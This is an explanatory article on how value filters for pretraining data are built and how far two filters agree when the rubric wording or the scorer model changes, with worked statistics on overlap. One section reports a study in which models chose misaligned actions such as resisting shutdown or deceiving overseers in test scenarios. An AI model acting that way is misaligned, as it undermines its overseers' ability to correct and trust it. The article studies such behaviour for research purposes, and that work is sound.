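# How far value filters for pretraining data agree when the rubric is reworded or the scorer model is changed

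## How a value filter turns a rubric into a training corpus

Pretraining is the long first stage in building a large language model. Developers gather a corpus, often hundreds of billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) taken mostly from web pages, and adjust the model's parameters so that it gets better at predicting the next token. A much shorter stage, post-training, then turns the model into an assistant, largely through example conversations. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) points out that pretraining accounts for the vast majority of the data a model sees, and that the model acquires most of its knowledge and capabilities there.

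Developers rarely train on all the text they have, partly because better text reduces the amount of training needed. *propella-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026) cites FineWeb-Edu, a web corpus filtered for educational value. Training on it matched the results of the next-best open dataset on a standard exam benchmark with about an eighth of the tokens. Some material is also hard to remove from a model after training. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) notes that methods for making a trained model forget harmful information can leave some of it behind or damage other abilities.

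The survey *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes data selection, which determines which documents to keep, from domain reweighting, which determines how much of each kind of text to sample. A value filter is a form of data selection that keeps or drops documents according to a score for values, ethics or depictions of AI. Its builder has to choose the exact wording of the scoring instruction and a model to apply it. It is an open question whether the corpus stays the same when either one changes.

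### From rubric to corpus

Idahl and colleagues trace the usual method to FineWeb-Edu in 2024. A large model scores a sample of documents, a small classifier learns to imitate the scores, and the developers run the classifier over the whole corpus and apply a cutoff to its scores. The safety filter in *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) follows this pattern closely enough to illustrate it.

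Value filtering starts with a rubric, the written instruction that sets out what to rate and on what scale. Maini and colleagues' rubric runs from 0 (suitable for all audiences, including children) to 5 (hate speech, violent threats, instructions for illegal acts). Mild profanity earns a 1, stereotypes without aggressive intent a 3, and slurs or conspiracy theories a 4. A document gets the highest level that applies. Rubrics can be much longer. Idahl and colleagues' rubric covers 18 properties in about 8,000 words, with worked examples and rules for telling neighbouring categories apart, and they spent about two weeks revising it.

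A language model, called the scorer model, then reads each document in a sample and scores it under the rubric. Maini and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to score part of FineWeb, a large public web corpus. They also tried five smaller models, and Meta's LLaMA models often gave a 4 or 5 where both GPT-4o-mini and human reviewers gave a 0. One LLaMA model gave a 4 to an article about a student's motorised sunglasses and listed "potential radiation exposure" among its reasons. A scorer's leniency is its general tendency to score high or low, and two models can differ in leniency even when they rank documents in much the same order.

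Large models cost too much to run on billions of pages, so developers train a distilled classifier, a small model that learns from the scorer's labels. Maini and colleagues took a model that converts text into vectors and added a layer that sorts those vectors into the six safety levels. Because most web pages score 0, they added 9,000 examples of toxic text and gave errors on unsafe documents more weight in training, accepting more false alarms to get fewer misses. A distilled classifier never matches the scorer exactly. Idahl and colleagues compared their best small model with Google's Gemini-3-Pro on 3,000 documents and got an agreement score of 0.779, where 1 would mean identical labels. Gemini-3-Flash, a general-purpose model that worked from the full rubric, agreed with Gemini-3-Pro less than the small model did.

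The classifier then scores the whole corpus. Minder and colleagues ran a released version of Maini and colleagues' classifier over about 1.15 trillion tokens in 579 GPU-hours. *Edu-QuRating* (2026), which filters for educational quality, reports about 2,300 GPU-hours for 322 million rows. Small classifiers can read only a limited stretch of text at a time, so long documents are scored in pieces and the scores are combined. *Safety Pretraining* uses the worst score for its embedding models, while *Edu-QuRating* uses the average. Using the worst score would penalize a courteous memoir with one vicious page much more than averaging would.

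The cutoff is the minimum score for keeping a document or, on a harm scale, for removing it. Developers can fix it in advance, as Minder and colleagues did when they treated any score of 3 or more as harmful. They can also choose the kept share, the fraction of the corpus to retain, and find the score that produces it. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes scoring 100,000 held-out documents to find the threshold that retains the desired share of tokens, typically 10%. The choice of cutoff strongly affects how much is removed. In Minder and colleagues' data, a filter that dropped scores of 3 and above would remove 4.7% of documents, while one that kept only zeros would remove 22.6%.

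The model is then trained on the remaining documents. A researcher who wants to compare filtered with unfiltered training has to hold the amount of data constant. Chen and colleagues built their filtered set from a larger pool so that both sets had the same number of examples. Minder and colleagues kept the harmful documents in their filtered model's training data but excluded them from the loss, the error signal that drives learning.

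### Two wordings and three documents

A small invented case shows where a change of wording and a change of scorer enter. Suppose a developer wants text that treats other people well, and writes this rubric:

> Wording A. Rate from 1 to 5 how much respect this text shows for the people it mentions or addresses. 1 = contempt, 3 = neutral or mixed, 5 = respect throughout. Answer with one number.

A colleague rewrites it to make the same request:

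> Wording B. On a scale of 1 to 5, how considerately does this text treat other people? 1 = not at all considerately, 5 = very considerately throughout. Reply with the score only.

Differences of this size are realistic. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) includes several supposedly equivalent prompts for rating, from 1 to 5, whether a predicted reply carries the same information as a reference reply. Some describe only the two ends of the scale, and another describes all five points.

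This example uses three documents. The first is a swimming instructor's blog post about teaching nervous adults. The second is a tenant's review of a letting agency, which is sarcastic about the agent, accurate about the lost deposit and full of useful warnings for other renters. The third is a forum post that calls the customers of a discount shop vermin. The developer keeps documents that score 4 or more. The scores below are also invented.

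| Document | Wording A, scorer X | Wording B, scorer X | Wording A, scorer Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructor's blog post | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Tenant's review | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Forum post | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Rewording changes the rubric before any model reads a document. "Respect" leaves room for a fair accusation, while "considerately" puts more weight on tone, so the review's score drops to 3. Changing the scorer has its effect one step later. Y gets the same rubric as X but scores the two better documents a point lower. In both cases, the distilled classifier learns from the changed labels and applies the change to every page in the corpus. Distillation should smooth out some random errors, since the classifier fits a pattern across thousands of labels, but it cannot correct a consistent shift.

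With the cutoff fixed at 4, the review is kept in one column out of three. If the developer instead keeps the two highest-scoring documents, the review is kept in all three, because its rank is the same in each. Setting the cutoff by the share of documents to keep therefore corrects for a uniform difference in leniency, but not for a change in order. A real corpus has many documents about as good as the review, and a new wording may raise the scores of some and lower the scores of others. How much of the kept set this replaces depends on the correlation between the two sets of scores and on the share kept.

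Results would also vary somewhat with no change to the rubric or the scorer. Minder and colleagues tuned a model to accept or reject short texts under a written rubric, then measured its agreement with human reviewers using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. With the same prompt, kappa could differ by about 0.13 from one run to the next. Any test of a paraphrased rubric needs repeat runs of an unchanged prompt as its baseline.

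### Keeping the best or removing the worst

Some filters keep the top-rated documents, while others flag the worst-rated. *Edu-QuRating* describes a filter that kept the 51.94 million of 322.25 million rows (16.12%) that passed all three of its percentile thresholds. Minder and colleagues' classifier flags the worst-rated 4.7% of documents, those with scores of 3 or more.

If a filter keeps only 4s and 5s, the tenant's review sits on the boundary, and a one-point drop removes it. A filter that removes only 1s keeps the review in every column of the table, and the forum post is the only document it removes.

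The overlap between two filters also depends on how much they remove. If two filters each remove 5 of 100 documents, they share at least 90 of the 95 that each keeps, even if they remove entirely different documents. The shared fraction (the documents that both filters keep, divided by the number each keeps) is therefore almost automatically high for filters that remove only a few of the worst documents, and comparing the removed documents is more informative. Two filters that each keep only the best 10 might have none in common, so the shared fraction of kept documents is already sensitive to disagreement.

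### Anthropic's filter for weapons information

Chen and colleagues, at Anthropic, tried to keep information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of pretraining. Their filter targets hazardous knowledge, so it does not meet the definition of a value filter, but it works the same way, and they compared a large scorer with a much smaller one. The large scorer was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a "constitution", a written account of what counts as harmful. The small one was a language model they fine-tuned on labelled examples.

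They had no labelled web pages to test on, so they generated a test set. The harmful documents were a model's answers to questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge, and the harmless ones were answers to ordinary chemistry and biology questions. The prompted large model reached an F1 score of 0.96 on this set, and the small model reached 0.94.

Precision is the share of flagged documents that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful documents that the classifier flags. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is low whenever either one is low. A classifier that flags everything in a half-harmful set has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67.

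When both classifiers score this high, they can't disagree much on the test set itself. Suppose the set has 100 harmful documents and each classifier's precision equals its recall. The large model then flags 96 harmful documents and 4 harmless ones, and the small model flags 94 and 6. Even if they miss entirely different harmful documents, they still flag 90 of the same ones.

That bound does not apply to real web pages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost too much to run on the whole corpus, so the small model did the scan, and Chen and colleagues also tried adding the prompted model as a second step. The two-step filter slightly increased the trained model's hazardous knowledge, although the prompted model had performed best on the test set. They suggest that this happened because real documents differ from the synthetic ones. They add that harm may be too nuanced to specify in a simple prompt, which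 is at least as much of a concern for a rubric about respect. The post does not report how many real documents both classifiers flagged.

The small model alone worked better. With a cutoff of 0.939, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed 2.9 of the 8.7 points above chance, the one-third reduction Chen and colleagues report. They found no significant drop on their tests of harmless abilities.

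### Text about AI, added and removed

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) found evidence that the outlook of pretraining text can shape how a model behaves. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of longer and higher-quality material, and varied only the content about AI systems. They then asked the models 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and two possible actions for an AI assistant, one of them misaligned, such as resisting shutdown or deceiving its overseers. The misalignment score is the rate at which a model picks the misaligned action.

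Tice and colleagues trained four versions of the model. One trained on unfiltered text, and another on text with documents about AI removed. The other two trained on unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AI systems behaving either badly or well in high-stakes situations. The synthetic documents covered scenarios similar to the questions drawn from articles. Tice and colleagues generated no documents to match the questions drawn from textbooks, so those questions are the better test of whether an effect generalises.

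| Training text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Documents about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding text about well-behaved AI cut the score from 45% to 9%, and removing text about AI cut it to 31%. The gap remained after post-training. With a system prompt that called for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model with added aligned documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, and the unfiltered model chose it 34% of the time. Tice and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat the runs with different random seeds, and their questions measure stated choices in short scenarios.

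The filter in this experiment was a keyword blocklist that caught general discussion of AI and negative mentions of intelligent non-human characters, such as the computer HAL 9000. It flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data, which Tice and colleagues replaced by resampling from the remaining documents. A blocklist has no rubric to paraphrase and no scorer model to replace. The study varied discourse about AI and did not apply a general values rubric, so it gives a reason to care which documents a value filter keeps but doesn't show how stable that selection would be.

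### Whether anyone has measured the overlap

As of October 2026, no published study appears to report how many documents two value filters both keep when only the rubric's wording or the scorer model differs. Researchers have measured related quantities.

*Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) counts the text that general web corpora share. FineWeb-2 and HPLT 2.0, which two teams built separately from the Common Crawl web archive, have 9.19 billion Turkish tokens in common. These corpora differ in their whole processing pipelines, and none of them is filtered for values, so the figure is weak evidence about the effect of rewording one instruction.

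In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), an audit of pretraining filters, two linguistics students independently decided whether to remove each of 500 sentences. They agreed on 85% of them, but kappa was only 0.46. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 72%, because one answer was much more common than the other for both students. The sample deliberately over-represented sentences on which automatic filters disagreed, so agreement might be higher on ordinary web text.

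The closest thing to a direct test is an audit by Minder and colleagues, who had Claude Opus 4.6 rescore documents that their distilled safety classifier had flagged, using the same six levels. Of 975 documents with a classifier score of 5, Opus confirmed 2.7% and placed 61% at 0 or 1. Typical false alarms included domain registration records, safety data sheets and source code. Opus gave a lower score to 85% of the documents that the classifier had scored 3, which puts them below the cutoff. Score-3 documents make up 2.7 of the 4.7 percentage points that the classifier flagged. If the audited samples are representative, a filter that used Opus's scores and the same cutoff would have let through at least six in ten of the flagged documents.

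Some of that gap is deliberate, since Maini and colleagues tuned the classifier to miss as little as possible. The audit also covered only flagged documents. Opus might have flagged others that the classifier passed, and without knowing how many, we can't calculate the overlap between the sets of documents the two would remove.

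## How much two filters share at a given score correlation

Researchers who compare two scorers usually report how well their scores correlate on the same documents, but a developer needs to know how many documents both filters would keep. The developer can estimate that count from the correlation after choosing what share of documents to keep and assuming a distribution for the scores. The estimate is often lower than one would expect from the correlation. If two sets of scores correlate at 0.7 and each filter keeps its top-scoring 10% of documents, a little under half of the documents that one filter keeps will also be in the other's selection.

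### Three correlation coefficients

Pearson's correlation, r, measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. Each document's difference from the average under one scorer is multiplied by its difference from the average under the other. The mean of these products is the covariance, and dividing it by both standard deviations gives r, which runs from −1 to 1. Because the formula subtracts each scorer's average, a more lenient scorer that adds a point to every document still correlates perfectly with the original. A few extreme documents can also dominate r. On a harm scale where most web pages score 0, two scorers can have a high r because they agree about a few very harmful pages, even if they disagree about nearly all the milder ones.

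Spearman's rho is Pearson's formula applied to ranks instead of scores. The worst page then ranks only one place below the second worst, so extreme scores have less influence. Rho still weights the whole list evenly, so a swap in the middle of the ranking, where neither filter would keep either document, lowers it as much as a swap across the cutoff.

Kendall's tau is the share of document pairs that both scorers put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. If they agree on 75% of pairs and disagree on the other 25%, tau is 0.5. Like rho, tau doesn't show where in the ranking the disagreements occur.

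The three coefficients run on different scales, so a tau of 0.7 and a Pearson correlation of 0.7 describe different levels of agreement. If the two scorers' scores follow a bivariate normal distribution with Pearson correlation r, then rho = (6/π) × arcsin(r/2) and tau = (2/π) × arcsin(r). Under that assumption, an r of 0.7 corresponds to a rho of 0.68 and a tau of 0.49, and a tau of 0.7 corresponds to an r of 0.89.

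### Counting the documents

Suppose a corpus has 10 million documents, and filters A and B each keep the 1 million that their own scorer rates highest. If the scores are normally distributed and their correlation r is 0.7, the documents divide as follows.

| | B keeps | B drops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A keeps | 468,000 | 532,000 | 1,000,000 |
| A drops | 532,000 | 8,468,000 | 9,000,000 |

The shared fraction, s, is 468,000 out of 1 million, or 47%. The Jaccard index, J, is 468,000 divided by the 1,532,000 documents that at least one filter keeps, or 0.31. If each filter keeps K documents, they share sK and together keep 2K − sK, so J = s/(2 − s). J is smaller than s unless the two sets are identical or have nothing in common. An "overlap" reported without naming the measure could mean 47% or 31% for the same two filters.

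Both figures are hard to interpret without knowing what fraction of documents the filters keep. Two filters that each kept a random fraction k would share, on average, a fraction k of the documents they kept, which here would be 10%, compared with 47%.

Simple percentage agreement makes two filters look most alike. A and B make the same decision about 8,936,000 of the 10 million documents, or 89%, but most of those are documents that both rejected. Random choice would produce 82% agreement. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.41. For filters that keep equally many documents, kappa = (s − k)/(1 − k), so readers can convert a published kappa to a shared fraction with s = k + kappa × (1 − k).

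That conversion makes it easier to interpret the audit *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, whose two annotators agreed on 85% of sentences, with a kappa of 0.46. If they gave the less common answer equally often, each gave it to about a sixth of the sentences, and the other annotator gave the same answer to 55% of those.

### Deriving the shared fraction

Let X and Y be the scores that A's and B's scorers give to a randomly chosen document, rescaled so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If X and Y are normally distributed, the cutoff c for a kept share k is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability k. It is 0 for a kept share of 50%, 1.28 for 10% and 2.33 for 1%. The shared fraction is then

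s = P(X > c and Y > c) / k.

At a kept share of 50% geometry gives the answer. Write Y as rX + √(1 − r²) × Z, where Z is a normal variable independent of X, and plot every document at the point (X, Z). The cloud of points is round, with no preferred direction. Filter A keeps the half of the plane where X is positive. Filter B keeps another half, with a boundary that also passes through the centre but is tilted by an angle of arccos(r). The documents that both keep lie in a wedge with an angle of π − arccos(r), which equals π/2 + arcsin(r). Dividing by the full circle, 2π, gives the probability that both filters keep a document, and dividing again by the kept share of one half gives

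s = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

If two scorers' scores are jointly normal with correlation r, filters that each keep the better half of a corpus share a fraction 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π of the documents they keep. William Sheppard published this result at the end of the nineteenth century. At r = 0.7, the shared fraction is about 75%. It also equals (1 + tau)/2, where tau is Kendall's rank correlation, and this is the fraction of document pairs that the two scorers put in the same order.

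For any other cutoff the boundaries miss the centre of the cloud, and the angle alone is not enough. Instead, take the documents that A keeps one at a time. A document with a score of x from A's scorer has an expected score of rx from B's, with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²) around it. The probability that B keeps it is Φ((rx − c)/√(1 − r²)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Averaging over all the documents that A keeps gives

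s = (1/k) × ∫ φ(x) Φ((rx − c)/√(1 − r²)) dx, for x from c to infinity,

where φ is the normal density. With r = 0.7 and a kept share of 10%, B keeps 30% of the documents that sit exactly on A's cutoff, 57% of those two standard deviations above A's average, and 87% of those three above it. Documents near the cutoff far outnumber those well above it, so the average comes to only 47%.

This integral has no simple closed form, but a computer evaluates it at once. Each cell below gives s, with J in brackets.

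| Correlation r | Each keeps 90% | Each keeps 50% | Each keeps 10% | Each keeps 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% (0.82) | 50% (0.33) | 10% (0.05) | 1% (0.005) |
| 0.5 | 92% (0.86) | 67% (0.50) | 32% (0.19) | 13% (0.07) |
| 0.7 | 94% (0.89) | 75% (0.60) | 47% (0.31) | 27% (0.15) |
| 0.8 | 95% (0.91) | 80% (0.66) | 56% (0.39) | 38% (0.23) |
| 0.9 | 97% (0.93) | 86% (0.75) | 69% (0.53) | 54% (0.37) |
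| 0.95 | 98% (0.95) | 90% (0.82) | 78% (0.64) | 67% (0.50) |

Overlap falls as the filters get stricter because a document at A's cutoff c has an expected score of rc from B's scorer, which is (1 − r)c below B's cutoff. At r = 0.7, this gap is 0.38 standard deviations when the filters keep 10% of documents and 0.70 when they keep 1%.

The table also shows how much scoring noise alone changes which documents a filter selects. If two runs of a scorer with the same prompt correlate at 0.9, filters built from each run share 69% of a 10% selection. If a paraphrased rubric's scores correlate with the original's at 0.8, the two filters share 56%. Most of that 44% turnover would occur without the paraphrase, since rerunning the original prompt changes 31% of the selection. This is one reason to average several scorings of each document.

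The share of kept documents two filters have in common depends only on how each filter orders the documents. The scores therefore need not be normal, as long as some order-preserving transformation of each scale would make them so. When the raw scores are not normal, Pearson's r on them is the wrong value to look up, and it is better to convert a rank correlation with r = 2 × sin(π × rho/6) or r = sin(π × tau/2). A reported rho of 0.7 then implies that the filters share about 48% of a 10% selection, and a reported tau of 0.7 implies about 68%.

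### Where the unshared documents rank

Personnel psychologists used the same arithmetic long before language models, with an applicant's test result as one score and later job performance as the other. Taylor and Russell (1939), in *The Relationship of Validity Coefficients to the Practical Effectiveness of Tests*, published tables of the proportion of new hires who would turn out satisfactory, given the correlation between test and performance, the proportion of current employees whose work is satisfactory, and the proportion of applicants hired (the "selection ratio"). When the last two are equal, the entry is the shared fraction. With both at 10% and correlations of 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the printed values are .32, .47, .56 and .69, the same as in the table above. The tables run from 5% to 95%, so filters that keep less than 5% need a separate calculation.

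Taylor and Russell argued that a hiring test with a correlation of 0.5 is more useful than their colleagues thought, who commonly judged it only 13% as good as a perfect test. They showed that in a firm where half the employees were satisfactory, hiring the top 30% on such a test would raise that share to 74%, and hiring only the top 10% would raise it to 84%.

If two filters, A and B, each keep 10% of documents and their scores have a correlation of 0.5, only 32% of the documents A keeps are in B's top tenth, but 84% are in the top half of B's ranking. Low overlap is therefore compatible with both filters choosing reasonable documents, just as two hiring tests can pick different people who are all good enough for the job.

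The other columns of Taylor and Russell's tables show how far below B's cutoff the documents kept only by A fall. At a correlation of 0.7, 47% of A's top tenth is in B's top tenth, 69% in B's top fifth, 82% in its top 30% and 95% in its top half. So of the million documents that A keeps in the example, B ranks about 220,000 in its second tenth, just below the cutoff, and about 50,000 in the bottom half of the corpus. At 0.9 the same figures are 69%, 91%, 98% and nearly 100%, so almost all the documents the filters disagree on are close to the cutoff.

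The 50,000 are the more worrying group for a developer with a value rubric. A reworded instruction has probably done little harm if it changes which of two similar blog posts gets in. If it moves a document from the top tenth to the bottom half, either the new wording has changed the criterion or the scorer has scored the document wrongly.

### The sample behind the correlation

The correlation between two scorers depends on which documents it is measured on. Suppose again that A's and B's scores correlate at 0.7 over a whole corpus. Among documents in A's top tenth, the correlation drops to 0.37, because A's scores vary little there while B's scores depart from them as much as they do elsewhere. In a test set drawn half from A's top tenth and half from its bottom tenth, the correlation rises to 0.87.

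The two scorers are the same in each case. A researcher who measured a correlation of 0.87 on the test set of extremes and looked it up in the table would expect the filters to share about 65% of a 10% selection, but they actually share 47%. Other test sets of clear cases, such as the synthetic answers on which Chen and colleagues compared their two classifiers, are likely to overstate agreement in the same way. Predicting overlap in a corpus requires a correlation measured on a random sample of that corpus.

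### Agreement at the top of the list

Under the normal model, a single correlation describes how well two scorers agree on all pages, from the worst to the best. Real scorers may agree much better in one part of that range than another.

Suppose two scorers rank 100 documents, putting the bottom 80 in the same order but ordering the top 20 independently at random. Spearman's rho between the two rankings is about 0.99. If each filter keeps its top 10, they share half of those documents on average, because each keeps a random ten of the same twenty. The normal model would have predicted 92%. If the scorers instead agree exactly on the top 10 and order the other 90 independently at random, rho falls to about 0.27, yet the filters share every document they keep.

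Statisticians use a copula to separate how two variables depend on each other from how each is distributed. The copula is a function that describes how the variables' ranks are related. When both filters set their cutoffs by the share of data to keep, the fraction they share depends only on the copula. The bivariate normal distribution has one of many possible copulas. Pappadà's *Modeling dependence with copulas*, lecture slides for a course on insurance data, lists rank correlations and "tail-dependence coefficients" as measures that a copula determines.

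The upper tail-dependence coefficient is the probability that one variable is above a high quantile given that the other is, in the limit as the quantile approaches 100%. For two filters, it is the value s approaches as the kept share shrinks towards zero. Under the normal copula it is zero for any r below 1, so sufficiently strict filters keep almost no documents in common. Under the t copula, documents that are extreme for one scorer are more often extreme for the other. With r = 0.7 and four degrees of freedom, which makes the tails fairly heavy, the coefficient is about 39%.

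Two variables can be strongly correlated and still have no tail dependence. OpenTURNS's *Tail dependence coefficients*, a documentation page for a statistical software library, gives the example of the Frank copula, whose upper coefficient is zero for every parameter value, including those that make the variables closely related overall. The page also describes estimating dependence at several quantile levels below the limit, and it cautions against levels so high that few data points lie beyond them. In a random sample of 10,000 scored documents, a filter that keeps 1% selects only 100, so a measured shared fraction of 27% would have a margin of error of about plus or minus nine percentage points.

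Employment tests can also have the same correlation with performance but differ in how reliably high scorers succeed. In *Alternatives to the Validity Coefficient for Reporting the Test-Criterion Relationship*, Allred (1991) invented data for two sets of 1,000 people, with a correlation of 0.65 between test scores and performance in each. In the first set, high scorers all perform well, while low scorers perform at every level. In the second, the test is more accurate for low scorers, and high scorers' performance varies widely. If success means scoring at least 25 out of 50 on performance, everyone in the top four of ten test-score bands succeeds in the first set, and far fewer do in the second.

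If the two measures were two scorers, documents that passed a strict filter on one would also pass a more lenient filter on the other in the first set, but not in the second. Allred recommends plotting the results or tabulating them by score band, which would work equally well for two value rubrics.

### Overlap at every depth

The table shows s changing with the kept share, and a developer who has not yet chosen a cutoff might want one summary across all of them. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, introduced rank-biased overlap (RBO) for a related problem, comparing the lists that different search engines return for the same query. Let A_d be the number of items that two lists share in their top d places, divided by d. Then

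RBO = (1 − p) × the sum over all depths d of p^(d−1) × A_d.

A_d is the shared fraction at depth d, so RBO is a weighted average of shared fractions with the most weight at the top. The parameter p, called persistence, sets how quickly the weights decline with depth. The average depth under these weights is 1/(1 − p).

RBO suits search better than filtering. *Don't Measure Once* (2026), a paper on measuring visibility in AI search, defines both the Jaccard index and RBO and notes that only RBO is sensitive to order. Order matters in search because people read results from the top, but a filter treats all the documents it keeps alike. If two otherwise identical lists swap their first two documents, RBO with p = 0.9 falls from 1 to 0.9, although any filter that keeps both documents would keep the same set from either list. To centre RBO on a cutoff of 1 million documents, p would have to be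 0.999999.

Rank-biased overlap does have one advantage for comparing finished corpora, because it can compare lists that have only some items in common. Corsi and Urbano (2024) point out in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* that the usual rank correlations cannot do this. A researcher who has two filtered corpora with their scores, but not the documents that each filter dropped, has two such lists. If only the documents are available, without scores, the Jaccard index is the natural choice.

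### Ties on a five-point scale

A normal variable almost never takes the same value twice, but thousands of documents get the same score on a 1-to-5 rubric. Suppose two scorers agree perfectly, and of every 100 documents, four score 5 and sixteen score 4. A developer who wants to keep 10% must take all the documents that scored 5 and choose 6 of every 16 that scored 4.

If each filter breaks ties at random, each of the 16 documents that scored 4 has a 6 in 16 chance of getting into each set. The 4 higher-scoring documents are in both sets, so the expected number in common is 4 + 16 × (6/16)² = 6.25 out of 10. Two scorers that give every document the same score therefore produce filters that share 62.5% of their documents on average, which corresponds to a Jaccard similarity (J) of 0.45. This is Corsi and Urbano's calculation for the average agreement between two rankings over every way of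 ordering the tied items.

Breaking ties by a fixed rule, such as document number, makes the two filters choose the same six. This is sensible when building a corpus, but it overstates agreement because some of the overlap comes from the rule and not the scorers. Corsi and Urbano found that breaking ties by document number inflated RBO in data from TREC, a long-running evaluation of search systems. On average, 26% of the documents in those search results had tied scores.

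Ties also affect correlation coefficients, and Kendall's tau has two common variants for handling them. Corsi and Urbano explain when to use each. Tau-a is the average tau over all ways of breaking the ties. It suits comparisons with a reference ranking, such as comparing a distilled classifier's scores with those of the scorer model it imitates. Tau-b corrects for the information that ties remove. It suits comparisons where neither ranking is the reference, such as comparing the scores from a rubric and its paraphrase.

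Keeping every document that scores 4 or higher avoids choosing at random among tied documents, because both filters then keep the same 20. But it gives up control over the kept share, which jumps from 4% at a cutoff of 5 to 20% at a cutoff of 4. A small change in how a scorer applies one level can then add or remove many documents. If B's scorer gave a 3 to half of the documents that A's gave a 4, A would keep 20 documents and B only 12, for a J of 0.6.

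### Leniency under a fixed cutoff

Two filters can rank every document identically and still produce quite different corpora. Suppose filter A keeps the 10% of documents that score above a fixed cutoff, 1.28 standard deviations above A's average score. Filter B uses the same cutoff score, but its scorer rates every document half a standard deviation higher. B therefore keeps every document more than 0.78 standard deviations above its own average, about 22% of the corpus.

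All three correlation coefficients between A's and B's scores are 1, but from a corpus of 10 million documents A keeps 1 million and B keeps 2.17 million. B keeps every document that A keeps, so the shared documents make up 100% of A's corpus but only 46% of B's, and the Jaccard index J is 0.46. J is the safer single number here because it doesn't depend on which corpus is the starting point, provided that the share of documents each filter keeps is reported with it. Without those shares, a J of 0.46 could also describe two filters that keep the same number of documents but choose different ones.

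A difference in spread has a similar effect. If B's scorer has the same average as A's but its scores are only 0.8 times as far from that average, the fixed cutoff admits 5.5% of the corpus instead of 10%. A scorer that avoids the ends of a five-point scale would behave like this.

Setting each filter's cutoff by the share of documents it keeps would undo both effects. When the filters also rank documents differently, leniency lowers J only slightly further. According to Taylor and Russell's tables, if A keeps 10%, B keeps 20% and the correlation is 0.7, then 69% of A's documents are in B's corpus. That gives a J of about 0.30, against 0.31 when both keep 10%. In the example, raising B's share from 10% to 20% adds about 220,000 documents that A keeps and about 780,000 that A drops, so the shared set and the combined set both grow by about half. B's corpus would still be twice the size of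 A's, which a developer would notice at once.

### Filters that drop the worst 1%

Filters that remove very little necessarily share most of what they keep, like the two that each removed 5 of 100 documents. If A and B each drop 100,000 of the 10 million documents and they drop none of the same ones, the shared fraction is still 99% and J is 0.98.

Under the normal model with a correlation of 0.7, two filters that each drop the worst 1% share 27% of the documents they remove. If each removes 100,000 documents, about 27,000 are the same, and filter B keeps the other 73,000 that filter A removes. A developer who wants to keep contempt or threats out of the training data would care much more about those 73,000 than about the 99.3% of kept documents that the filters share.

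Kappa is 0.26 whether calculated from the kept documents or the removed ones, so it is a useful check on a high shared fraction. It does not show which documents caused the disagreement.

### Tokens instead of documents

Models train on tokens, and documents vary in length from a line to a book, so two filters can share a larger or smaller fraction of their tokens than of their documents. The earlier pair of filters, which each keep 1 million documents and share 468,000, have 47% of their documents in common. If the shared documents average 2,000 tokens and the unshared ones 500, the filters have 78% of their tokens in common. If the averages are reversed, they share only 18%.

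A document's score is probably related to its length. A long document has more chances to fail if the filter takes the worst score among the document's pieces than if the filter averages them. Two filters that differ in this setting would therefore tend to disagree most about long documents, and a count of documents would understate how much of the training text had changed. Weighting each document by its token count in both the numerator and the denominator of s or J corrects for this. A kept share also needs a unit, either documents or tokens, because the best 10% of documents may hold much more or less than 10% of the tokens.

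## Experiments that reword the rubric

Four studies from 2026 changed only the wording of the instruction and kept the scorer model and the scored items fixed. They come from research on "LLM-as-a-judge", in which a language model grades text, usually another model's answers. A judge does the same job as the scorer model in a value filter. None of them used a values rubric or scored pretraining documents, so we can only infer from them how far two value filters would overlap.

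### Two wordings and a repeat run

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, gave 880 items to 25 scorer models. They wrote five versions of the instruction for each of four tasks, which makes ten pairs per task, and presented each item with both instructions from one pair. One factuality pair is "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only" and "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO". The text of the item was byte-identical under both instructions.

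The sensitivity score is the share of pairs on which a model makes the same decision under both wordings. It doesn't measure whether the decisions are right, so a model that makes the same wrong decisions both times scores 1. On coherence, a 1-to-5 rating of how well a summary holds together, the score ranged from 0.56 to 0.89 across the 25 models, with a median of 0.76. On factuality, it ranged from 0.79 to 0.98.

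Some of that disagreement is the noise floor, which is how often a model disagrees with itself when the same prompt is run twice. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore ran each prompt twice, measured how often the model agreed with itself, and subtracted that from its agreement across wordings. The table gives the average remaining loss in agreement, over the models that agreed with themselves often enough to support the comparison.

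| Task | Decision | Items | Agreement lost to rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Rate a summary from 1 to 5 | 250 | 18.1 points |
| Factuality | Is the statement true, yes or no | 250 | 5.7 points |
| Preference | Which of two chatbot responses is better | 130 | 4.5 points |
| Relevance | Which of two passages better answers a query | 250 | 3.4 points |

Several models came from the same developer and probably share weaknesses, so Bellibatlu and colleagues also grouped them by developer. In that analysis, only the coherence and factuality losses clearly exceeded 2 points, the smallest effect they considered meaningful.

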